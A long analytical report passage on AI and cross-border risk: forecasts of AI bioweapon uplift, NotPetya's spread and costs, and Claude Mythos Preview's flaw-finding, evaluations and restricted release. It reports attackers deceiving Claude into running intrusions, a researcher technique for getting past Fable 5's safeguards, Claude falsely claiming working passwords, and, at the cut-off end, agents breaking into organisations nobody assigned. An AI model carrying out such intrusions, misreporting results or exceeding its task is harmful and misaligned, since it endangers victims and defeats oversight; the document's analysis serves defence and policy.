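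A month later Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave a similarly qualified warning. According to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*, he said that biological weapons were the misuse of AI he gave most weight to, and that the danger was "not yet realised". He worried that people with little skill might gain dangerous knowledge if safeguards failed, and that AI might produce new pathogens. He also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre, whose task, according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*, is to "separate the bluster from the realities".

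McCallum said that his service had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. He may have seen secret evidence, but he did not claim to have caught anyone using AI to make a biological weapon.

### Whether laboratory work will keep the odds long

Biologists disagree about how much the difficulty of laboratory work still protects against misuse. In April 2026 several biosecurity experts told the New York Times that chatbots had given them detailed advice on turning pathogens into weapons (SFist, *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons*, 2026). David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said one chatbot "was answering questions that I hadn’t thought to ask it". The companies replied that the answers drew on public information and did not enable real harm. Other experts said an attack would still take a lot of expertise.

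Relman knew what to ask and could judge the replies, whereas the Boston novices, who also used models without filters, often could not. His experience is alarming mainly because it suggests that AI could help a trained person with bad intentions.

Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, argues in a passage quoted on the blog Noahpinion that although most biological designs fail, an attacker needs only one to work, and AI design tools might supply many. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, to use an illustrative figure, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the weapon were contagious, no country could count on its borders to keep it out.

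That calculation depends heavily on the designs being independent. If all 100 share a flaw that the design tool cannot detect, they may all fail. Each attempt also takes materials, time and skilled work, so a small group could not try designs as fast as a computer could suggest them. Esvelt thinks these physical barriers are weaker than his colleagues believe, and that screening of DNA orders is inadequate. He also says tools good enough for his scenario do not exist yet.

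His most striking evidence is his claim that a chatbot combined known facts from separate fields to describe a form of biological weapon he had not realised was possible. He has good reason to keep the details to himself, but without them other scientists cannot check how dangerous the idea is.

Sceptics argue mainly that a shortage of data limits what AI can do in biology. A computer can check a proof by itself, but only experiments can show whether a biological design works, and models trained on small amounts of biological data soon stop improving. The Nuclear Threat Initiative also lists data among the main bottlenecks. Ramez Naam, a futurist who debated the question with the blogger behind Noahpinion, holds that even AI could not create a civilisation-ending virus. The blogger replies that existing research may contain dangerous combinations that no human has noticed, and that AI companies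 are buying both biological data and robotic laboratories to produce more of it.

The shortage of data is a stronger reason to doubt that AI will help people make novel weapons than known ones, because someone copying an existing weapon does not need to discover whether it works. Poor laboratory skills are an obstacle to making both, but mainly for novices. Neither argument gives much reason for reassurance about a trained team using AI to reproduce a known weapon, which is close to the case described in Anthropic's finding about Mythos 5.

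### From capability to probability

Greater success in the laboratory does not lead directly to more epidemics, because someone must also want to cause one, obtain materials, avoid arrest and produce something that spreads. Researchers have no record of past AI-assisted epidemics from which to calculate the odds, so they have asked experts to estimate the odds instead.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several specified abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Over ten years, a constant annual risk of 0.3% would give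 about a 3% chance of at least one such epidemic, and 1.5% would give about a 14% chance.

The study considered new safeguards in separate scenarios, so its 1.5% estimate covers the effect of the abilities without any response from governments or companies.

The laboratory trial gave a rare chance to check the experts' judgement on a closely related question. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they were known. The group consisted of biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

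| Median prediction for the core sequence | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' estimates were the least accurate, although the groups were small and the difference could be partly chance. Perhaps people who have worked in laboratories for decades forget how hard it was to begin. Their error is a reason not to rely on specialists alone to estimate what amateurs could do.

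The same forecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether from an accident or an attack, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%, but they disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 0.005% to 1%.

Three months later, 65 of the respondents answered again after seeing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This change is modest given how surprising the results were, but it is reasonable if novices account for only a small part of the danger.

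Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters what result from a future trial would change their minds. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, the median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. The forecasters predicted that only 7% of the AI group would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. AI has improved faster on written tests than most forecasters expected, but it helped novices in the laboratory in 2025 less than they expected.

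## How NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies worldwide

Malicious software, or malware, can also copy itself from one country to another, and making it doesn't require a laboratory. On 27 June 2017, computers across Ukraine restarted and displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin. Paying was useless because no key existed that could restore the data. Researchers named the malware NotPetya. Its makers had built it to destroy data, though it looked like a tool for extortion.

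The British and US governments blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, and American officials named the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that the malware had also infected Russian computers, according to Fortune (2018). The Russian victims included the state oil company Rosneft.

The attackers broke into the servers of a small family firm in Kyiv that made M.E.Doc, an accounting program that nearly every business in Ukraine used to file taxes. They sent out the malware through the firm's ordinary update channel. WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018) reports that the malware struck more than 22 Ukrainian banks, six power companies and at least four hospitals in Kyiv. A senior official estimated that the country lost the data on a tenth of its computers.

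The Danish shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc installed on a single computer in Odessa. From there the malware spread to Maersk's offices around the world, and 17 of the company's 76 port terminals stopped working, including those in Los Angeles, Rotterdam and Mumbai. At the terminal in Elizabeth, New Jersey, where about 3,000 trucks arrive on a good day, the queue stretched for miles before police turned the drivers away.

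### Two routes at once

NotPetya got into Ukrainian companies through a common dependence, a program they all used. It then reached other countries mostly by spreading from computer to computer inside the networks of multinational companies. These networks crossed borders, so an office in Odessa could infect one in Copenhagen within minutes. NotPetya could spread this way because the companies had another common dependence, Microsoft Windows.

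NotPetya also spread with the help of a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked in April 2017. Microsoft had already published a fix for the flaw the tool exploited, but many companies had not installed it, and one unpatched computer could expose patched ones on the same network.

Unlike the 1977 influenza, which could pass between any two strangers in the same room, NotPetya needed a connected network, so a foreign company without a link to an infected one was fairly safe. NotPetya also spread much faster. It took down the network of one large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds, which left no time for anything like a border check or a telephone call between governments.

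### What the attack cost

For eight large companies, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, collected the losses from company filings and news reports.

| Company | Reported loss | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Merck (medicines) | $670 million | Lost sales, manufacturing costs and repairs in 2017 |
| FedEx (deliveries) | $400 million | Lost revenue at its European subsidiary, and repairs |
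| Maersk (shipping) | $300 million | Lost revenue, repairs and other extraordinary costs |
| Mondelez (food) | $180 million | $84 million for investigation and repairs, the rest lost sales |
| Reckitt Benckiser (consumer goods) | $117 million | Losses equal to 1% of annual sales |
| Nuance (dictation for hospitals) | $92 million | $68 million in lost revenue, $24 million for repairs |
| Beiersdorf (skin care) | $43 million | Apparently mostly sales that slipped into the next quarter |
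| WPP (advertising) | $15 million | Costs before insurance |

These figures add up to about $1.8 billion, but other counts differ. A list on the digital newsstand Zinio gives $870 million for Merck and adds $384 million for Saint-Gobain, a French construction company. The figures also rose as the companies learned more. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Year in Review*, written at the end of 2017, still put FedEx's loss at $300 million and the total for all companies that had reported losses at $1.2 billion.

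The US government's estimate was far higher, at more than $10 billion. Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, confirmed the figure to WIRED, which does not explain how the White House reached it. The highest published figures for each of the nine companies add up to only $2.4 billion, less than a quarter of the estimate. The rest may well be real, since Ukraine lost so many computers and private companies did not have to report their losses, but nobody outside the government can check it.

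Adding up lost sales also overstates the worldwide damage, because some of those sales went to competitors. When Maersk could not take bookings, some of its customers paid other carriers.

### Blackouts that stayed local

The hackers behind NotPetya, a GRU group known as Sandworm, had already attacked Ukraine's power grid twice. In December 2015 they switched off 30 substations in the west of the country, leaving about 230,000 customers without electricity for one to six hours. A year later they cut off roughly a fifth of Kyiv's supply for about an hour. These were the first confirmed blackouts caused by hackers, and they did not spread beyond Ukraine.

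The same attackers did worldwide damage with an attack on office computers but only local damage with attacks on a power grid, because office computers are more alike than industrial equipment is. Software that destroys data in Kyiv will do the same in Copenhagen. But power stations and factories differ in their machines, settings and safety devices, so a command that opens a switch in one substation may do nothing in the next. Attackers who want to cause physical damage usually have to study one site for months, and much of what they learn is useless elsewhere. Staff can also run much of the equipment by hand, as Ukrainian engineers did in 2015 when they drove to the substations and restored power.

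Stuxnet, malware that researchers discovered in 2010, copied itself onto about 100,000 computers in many countries. But the only machinery it is known to have damaged was at a uranium enrichment plant in Iran, because its makers had designed it for the equipment there.

An attack on infrastructure therefore does not necessarily have global effects. Attackers can stop a plant without understanding its machines if the company needs its office computers to operate. The Colonial Pipeline, the largest for refined oil products in the United States, stopped for several days in 2021 after criminals attacked the company that runs it. Countries with connected grids can also lose power together, which is a shared risk at the regional level. In April 2025, most of Spain and Portugal lost power in a blackout that was not caused by an attack.

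### A failure without an attacker

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and some banks and broadcasters could not work normally. The harm was widespread because so many organisations relied on the same software, and the fault did not spread from one computer to another.

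CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many computers one at a time, which took days. According to Microsoft, fewer than 1% of Windows computers crashed, but the disruption was large because CrowdStrike's customers were disproportionately airlines, hospitals and other organisations that many people depend on.

China escaped most of the CrowdStrike outage because few Chinese organisations bought the company's products. The United States and Australia, which are far apart but share many suppliers, both suffered badly. Dependence on common suppliers therefore exposes countries very unequally. A government that keeps foreign software out of its important systems protects itself from some failures abroad, but it is still exposed to failures at its own suppliers, as Ukraine was with M.E.Doc.

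The CrowdStrike failure also suggests how much damage an attacker could do by taking over the updates of a more widely used product than M.E.Doc. CrowdStrike told its customers how to repair their computers, whereas an attacker would try to make repair impossible.

### How trade carries the damage

An attack can harm a company even if none of its computers are infected. When the terminal in Elizabeth closed, exporters had to find other ships or pay for air freight, and refrigerated containers needed another power source before the food in them rotted.

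Crosignani and colleagues tried to measure these indirect losses. They identified 233 customers of the eight companies and compared them with similar firms that had bought from someone else. For example, they would compare an American maker of medical equipment that shipped with Maersk with one that shipped with a competitor. After the attack, the customers' yearly profits fell by 1.3% of their assets relative to the other firms, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.5%.

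From this they estimated that the customers lost $7.3 billion, four times as much as the eight companies themselves. This estimate is less reliable than it looks. The averages they publish imply that the customers together made about $560 billion a year in profits and owned about $9 trillion in assets. The $7.3 billion is 1.3% of the profits, but the fall they measured was 1.3% of the assets, which would be nearly $120 billion a year. A loss that large is hard to believe, since it would be a fifth of the customers' profits, and the few giant firms that own most of the assets probably lost proportionally less than the average customer. *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers of companies directly* (Roland, 2020) reported that the first version of the study had put the loss at $15 billion. The study is good evidence that customers lost money, but weak evidence that they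 lost four times as much as the eight companies.

Customers of a company hit by NotPetya had no measurable loss if they had at least five suppliers in that company's industry, while those with four or fewer lost 2.9% of their assets. Customers borrowed more from their banks and did not noticeably cut jobs or investment. Within six months they had found new suppliers, and the following year they were more likely to drop the old ones. Crosignani and colleagues found no effect on the customers' own customers.

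The damage therefore spread one step along supply chains and then faded. A firm that misses a delivery can absorb part of the loss by using its stocks, buying elsewhere or borrowing, so less of it reaches other firms. But NotPetya struck when the economy was growing and banks were willing to lend. Firms would absorb less in a recession or if all the suppliers in an industry stopped at once. Influenza, by contrast, can make the tenth person in a chain of infections as ill as the first.

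Later attacks on factories and ports followed a similar route. In 2025 hackers broke into the office systems of the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. According to London Business School, the company's British factories closed, production stopped at its sites abroad, and the disruption reached suppliers and dealers in markets such as France and Germany. In 2021 an attack on Transnet, the South African port operator, halted container terminals in Durban, a port that landlocked Zambia and Zimbabwe also use.

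A failure could spread faster through banks than through factories, because banks have no stock of payments to draw on when incoming payments stop. MBA NewsLink's *New York Fed Warns of Financial System ‘Pre-Mortem’ Cyber Risk* describes a model in which an attack that disables any one of the five most active American banks affects, on average, 38% of the payments network. The model covers only the United States. An outage would probably also affect foreign companies, since they too settle bills in dollars, but the 38% figure does not measure the effect on them.

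### A Chinese shutdown and the pandemic

An attack on a large enough economy might overwhelm these buffers. *The global AI threat has arrived* (2026), by management professor Yang and law professor Zhang, was written in response to Claude Mythos Preview, which is exceptionally good at finding software flaws. Yang and Zhang imagine a cyberattack that paralyses China's energy system and closes much of its industry. They compare the effect with that of the COVID-19 lockdowns, which closed Chinese factories for weeks. They expect such an attack would cause shortages of medicines and industrial parts, send prices soaring and give the United States and China a strong incentive to negotiate.

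They compare such an attack only to the lockdowns in China. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites them for the broader claim that it would have global effects "similar to the COVID pandemic". That claim is much too strong, because the pandemic killed millions of people and did most of its economic damage after the virus had reached other countries and they had shut down too. In 2020 the world economy shrank by about 3%, although China's grew by about 2%.

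The narrower comparison is testable because economists have studied how China's lockdown in early 2020 affected other countries. In *Covid-19 Shocking Global Value Chains*, Eppinger, Felbermayr and colleagues (2020) used a model of world trade to separate the lockdown's effects from those of the virus itself. They found moderate welfare losses in most other countries, while a few gained because buyers turned to them instead of China. They also calculated that the median country's loss would have been 40% smaller if countries had traded only finished goods, not parts and materials.

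Qianxue Zhang (2021), an economist at the University of Warwick, modelled the lockdown of Hubei, the province where the outbreak began, and found that China suffered most but that the effects on the United States and Britain were "sizeable". The shock also reached French firms through their suppliers. *Supply Shocks in Supply Chains* (Lafrogne-Joussier, Martin and Mejean, 2022) used company records to show that the imports of French firms that bought parts from China fell further behind those of other firms between February and April 2020, and that their sales at home and abroad suffered.

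So a Chinese shutdown of several weeks would hurt much of the world, but on this evidence most countries would face a costly disruption rather than a catastrophe. A sudden blackout might be worse than the 2020 lockdown, which began around the Lunar New Year, when factories close anyway and their customers have stocked up. A blackout would also stop ports, refineries and water pumps that kept running during the lockdown.

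The bigger weakness in Yang and Zhang's scenario is that they do not explain how attackers would keep a huge country's energy system down for weeks. The Ukrainian blackouts lasted hours. Parts from China often spend a month or more at sea, so a two-day outage might hardly affect a factory in Europe. To shut down Chinese industry for weeks, attackers would probably have to damage equipment at many different sites or find a weakness common to all of them.

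### Repair and punishment

Most of NotPetya's victims recovered quickly. Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, during which it worked on paper and lost only about 20% of its shipping volume. But FedEx's customers still had delays after six weeks, and some containers stayed lost in ports for three months. Bossert said nobody had died. AI played no part in the attack, so NotPetya, like the 1977 influenza, shows only how far harm can spread.

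The United States sanctioned the GRU in March 2018 in response to NotPetya, and the European Union did the same in 2020. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six GRU officers over NotPetya and the attacks on the Ukrainian grid, but Russia has not handed them over. No treaty followed. Experts from twenty governments, including Russia's, had agreed at the United Nations in 2015 that states should not intentionally damage each other's critical infrastructure, but the rule was voluntary and did not prevent NotPetya two years later.

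Even so, Russia may have become more careful. When it invaded Ukraine in 2022, its hackers again used malware that destroys data, but Microsoft observed that they confined it to particular networks inside the country. They may have wanted to avoid hitting Russian companies again, or to avoid provoking NATO.

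## Claude Mythos Preview and software flaws shared by every country

NotPetya used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had already fixed. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers had not known about. They included flaws in every major operating system and web browser, which people use in every country.

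### The race to install a fix

If a hospital in Nairobi and a bank in Oslo use the same version of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, they have the same software flaws. An attacker who learns to exploit one of those flaws can try it against both over the internet, without self-spreading malware like NotPetya. Neither the hospital nor the bank can do much about a flaw that nobody has told them about. The risk is therefore shared, even if each break-in does only local damage.

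A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Once someone reports it, the maker has to write a fix and users have to install it. Publishing the fix also alerts attackers, who can look for computers that still have the flaw.

An organisation is vulnerable from the day attackers have a working attack until the day it installs the fix. If attackers need 30 days after the fix appears to build an attack, an organisation that installs the fix in a week is safe, and one that takes 90 days is vulnerable for 60. If AI lets attackers finish in 2 days, the first organisation is vulnerable for 5 days and the second for 88.

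This calculation applies only when defenders find the flaw first, because if attackers do, even a diligent organisation is vulnerable until somebody notices.

### What Mythos Preview found

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. In Linux, the model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. The developers had fixed all of these flaws before the announcement.

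The total is harder to check, because Anthropic was describing its own product and gave technical details only of flaws that the software's makers had already fixed. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets the company prove later what it knew in April without helping attackers in the meantime. Publishing hashes was sensible, but outsiders can't use them to judge how serious the flaws are.

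Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public. Instead, its Project Glasswing programme gave access to organisations that could use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain.

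In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepted Anthropic's reason for restricting access to the model, which was to give the software industry time to prepare.

All eleven launch partners are American, but their work also benefits people in other countries. When the maintainers of FFmpeg fix a flaw, anyone in the world can download the repaired version. Programs that matter in only one country are less likely to benefit. The maker of M.E.Doc, for example, would not have been on a list of the world's largest software companies.

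Anthropic also argued that the model's abilities were another reason the United States and its allies had to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. This is in tension with the programme's aim of protecting software that everyone uses, including hospitals in rival countries. The two aims are compatible only while the lead mainly helps defenders, or while the leading countries share the fixes.

### Tests on simulated networks

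The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, independently checked some of Anthropic's claims and published its results in April in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level exercises, in which a model must break into a small system. No model had completed any exercise at that level before April 2025.

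AISI also has two "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an attacker must complete a long chain of steps. One of them, *The Last Ones*, imitates a company network and has 32 steps. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

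The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which the institute tested in May, finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview's rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement, because with ten attempts each, two versions with the same true success rate would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

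The second range is better evidence of improvement. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes *Cooling Tower* as a seven-step simulated attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs pumps and valves. The April version of Mythos Preview never finished it because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the test showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer version was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

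AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, the figure was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which is nearly a threefold increase in a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is nearly a sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did better than either trend predicted. But only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests could no longer measure its limit.

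### A defended network is harder

In both ranges, the attacker starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. Nobody is watching for intruders, and much of the usual security software is absent. Setting off an alarm has no consequences, whereas in a defended company staff might respond by disconnecting the affected machine within minutes. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks by itself, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

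The tests could also understate what the model can do. AISI allowed each attempt 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at that limit. At the price Anthropic set for participants after their free use ended, 100 million tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on how many the model read rather than wrote. A skilled person might charge no more than that for 20 hours of work, so the main advantage to an attacker may be scale rather than price. Few people have the skill, but someone with enough money can run many copies of a model at once.

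A large bank employs people to watch its network around the clock, but a small town's water company may have nobody watching at night. The simulated network therefore resembles the water company's much more closely than the bank's. Countries with few security specialists probably have more organisations that are vulnerable in this way.

Other companies matched the April result quickly. The Decoder also shows that GPT-5.5 averaged around 22 steps on the company network, about the same as Mythos Preview. By June Anthropic was describing GPT-5.5 as widely available, so restricting Mythos Preview had kept this level of ability scarce for about two months at most, except where GPT-5.5's own safeguards blocked requests. Developers of open-weight models may reach the same level later.

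### The espionage campaign of 2025

Attackers were already using AI extensively before Mythos Preview existed. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that it attributed to GTG-1002, its name for a group working for the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, did not name the victims but described the targets as about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

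This was the campaign that Bengio and colleagues cited, in which AI did 80–90% of the work. The attackers chose the targets and deceived Claude about the work's purpose. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means about five, the attackers succeeded against roughly one target in six. They stole information, but Anthropic described no damage to equipment or interruption of services. Anthropic banned the attackers' accounts over the following ten days and notified the organisations affected.

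Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which reduced the time they saved.

Several security specialists doubted how independently the AI had worked. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Daniel Card, who called the announcement "a marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler, who did not believe the attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces that let other organisations recognise the same intruder. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that without these indicators, other possible victims could not check whether the group had attacked them too.

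The last criticism seems the strongest. Anthropic saw the requests and could measure how much of the work its model did, but outsiders had to trust its account. The 80–90% figure also doesn't measure uplift, because a well-funded state group might have broken into the same organisations with human hackers and ordinary tools, perhaps more slowly. The campaign is good evidence that AI can do most of the work in an intrusion, but weaker evidence that it made these intrusions possible.

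### Smaller groups and larger numbers of victims

Later cases show more clearly how AI helps people without state backing. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. After studying them, it concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they organised the AI's work rather than for their technical skill.

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes a Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, with at least two undergraduate members. The group targeted about fifty organisations worldwide. Its AI agents searched for flaws in network equipment and reported more than a dozen possible zero-day vulnerabilities in one month. Some of these may prove false or harmless, but publicly available Claude models appear to have already been helping attackers look for new flaws.

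In another case, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. As with M.E.Doc, the attackers reached many organisations through one supplier, but here they stole data rather than destroying it.

Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several of these groups, which addresses part of the criticism of its 2025 report. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos-class models. This is encouraging, but Anthropic can detect misuse only of its own models and may miss some of it. Its published cases are also the most notable ones, so they can't be used to estimate how common AI-assisted attacks are.

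### Attacks on water, power and hospitals

The best-documented AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure took place in Monterrey, Mexico. Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign* reports that an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against nine Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. One target was Monterrey's water and drainage utility, which the attacker broke into in January, according to SecurityWeek.

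The industrial security company Dragos helped investigate the intrusion. Its *AI in the Breach* identifies Claude as the main technical operator of the attack, which badly compromised the utility's office network. The attacker then tried and failed to reach the systems that control the water equipment. Even with access, the attacker would have had to learn how to disrupt the equipment.

The evidence on electric power is weaker. The ShinyHunters affiliates also broke into an energy company and claimed they could control the current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic reported the claim but did not report any use of this ability. The Changsha group's fifty or so targets included energy and healthcare organisations, but the break-ins Anthropic described were at an education company, a retailer and a government agency.

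For hospitals, the main risk so far has been extortion. In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish their data. Some of them were in healthcare and the emergency services. Publishing a hospital's data can harm patients, but it does not stop the hospital from treating them.

None of these cases is confirmed to have interrupted water, electricity or medical care. They support the claim that AI makes break-ins easier, but give little reason to think that it has overcome the difficulty of causing physical damage. The newer Mythos Preview's success on *Cooling Tower* suggests that causing such damage may become easier, but one seven-step simulation cannot represent the many different machines that real utilities use.

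### Nineteen days in June

*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing by early June 2026. Other countries could benefit from the fixes these firms produced, but could not use the model to examine their own software unless Anthropic admitted them.

Britain had a closer view of Mythos Preview than most governments because AISI tested it. AISI's experts also tested the safeguards of a later model before release. In April, AISI urged organisations to install security updates, control access and keep logs, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published advice on using AI to find flaws.

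On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using either version.

The order covered foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone, including Americans. Its other models remained available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

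The letter did not specify the danger. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company's staff found that several older models and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same flaws.

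If that is right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could get from a Chinese competitor. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a commercial interest in this conclusion. It also acknowledged that no developer can make a model completely resistant to such tricks, and the government had good reason to worry that someone would find a more serious one. But nationality was a poor way to separate attackers from defenders. The order shut out engineers protecting foreign hospitals and, in practice, American ones too.

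The restrictions ended in stages, starting on 26 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, nineteen days after the suspension. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. US organisations got Mythos 5 back first, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for the remaining domestic and foreign partners.

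Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) cites an expert who predicted that the suspension would "reverberate" across the Asia-Pacific region. Foreign governments now had a clear reason not to build their defences around an American model, because Washington could cut off access overnight without explaining why. They might pay for a weaker model they can run themselves, or buy from China. Wingrove and Metz also report that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the US government had approved, so the problem extended beyond Anthropic.

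Anthropic adopted a stricter filter to bring back Fable 5. The filter blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupted more harmless programming work. This mainly affects defenders whom the company has not approved for wider access, since approved defenders can use a less restricted model.

On 6 October the company expanded its Cyber Verification Program, in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access. Glasswing members move to the Specialized Access level. Screening applicants by the work they do is probably better than screening them by nationality, but a small utility with no security team may have nobody who qualifies.

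### Who benefits more

Defenders have some advantages over attackers. A software company can examine its own code before selling it, and one repair can protect millions of users. An attacker who finds a flaw can use it only until someone fixes it. Anthropic expects AI to eventually give defenders a lasting advantage, because it can help them write software with fewer flaws.

Defenders must still repair the flaws they find, however. Mythos Preview found thousands, and people must check that each repair doesn't break anything else. An attacker needs only one flaw that works and doesn't care about breaking other things. Attackers can also use AI to respond to defences. A group that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage had agents that identified when security products detected its malware, then altered the malware until it went undetected. Such a group once needed time and skilled labour to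 respond to each new detection.

Whether AI helps a country may depend less on the model than on how quickly the country's organisations install fixes. Suppose defenders find a flaw that attackers had a 10% chance of finding and could have used for 300 days. If defenders had not found it, organisations would have been exposed to attack for an average of 30 days. Now suppose defenders publish a fix and attackers need two days to work out how to exploit the flaw. An organisation that installs the fix in a week is exposed for 5 days, so it benefits from the discovery. One that takes 90 days is exposed for 88, and would have been safer if defenders had not found the flaw.

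This changes if attackers have equally good tools. If their chance of finding the flaw rises from 10% to 50%, leaving it hidden means 150 days of vulnerability on average, so even the slow organisation benefits from the fix. These numbers are illustrative, and attackers will not exploit every flaw. But the example suggests why a programme like Glasswing can be right for the world as a whole and still leave some countries worse off for a while.

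Organizations sometimes have practical reasons for installing fixes slowly. A water company may have to stop its pumps to update the computers that control them, and some equipment is so old that its maker no longer issues fixes. A poor country may have many such machines and few people who can replace them. Money and staff to repair known flaws would help those countries more than access to a model that finds flaws.

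Richer countries also have a selfish reason to pay for this. An attacker can use a poorly protected computer abroad to hide the origin of an attack, or enter a multinational company through its weakest office, as NotPetya did with Maersk.

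## AI agents that entered outside systems in 2026

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their own agents had broken into organisations nobody had told them to attack, whereas a person chose the victim in the intrusions described so far. Most of these agents were being tested at the time. No outsider was misusing them, so these were cases of loss of control.

### Seven hundred agents at Hugging Face

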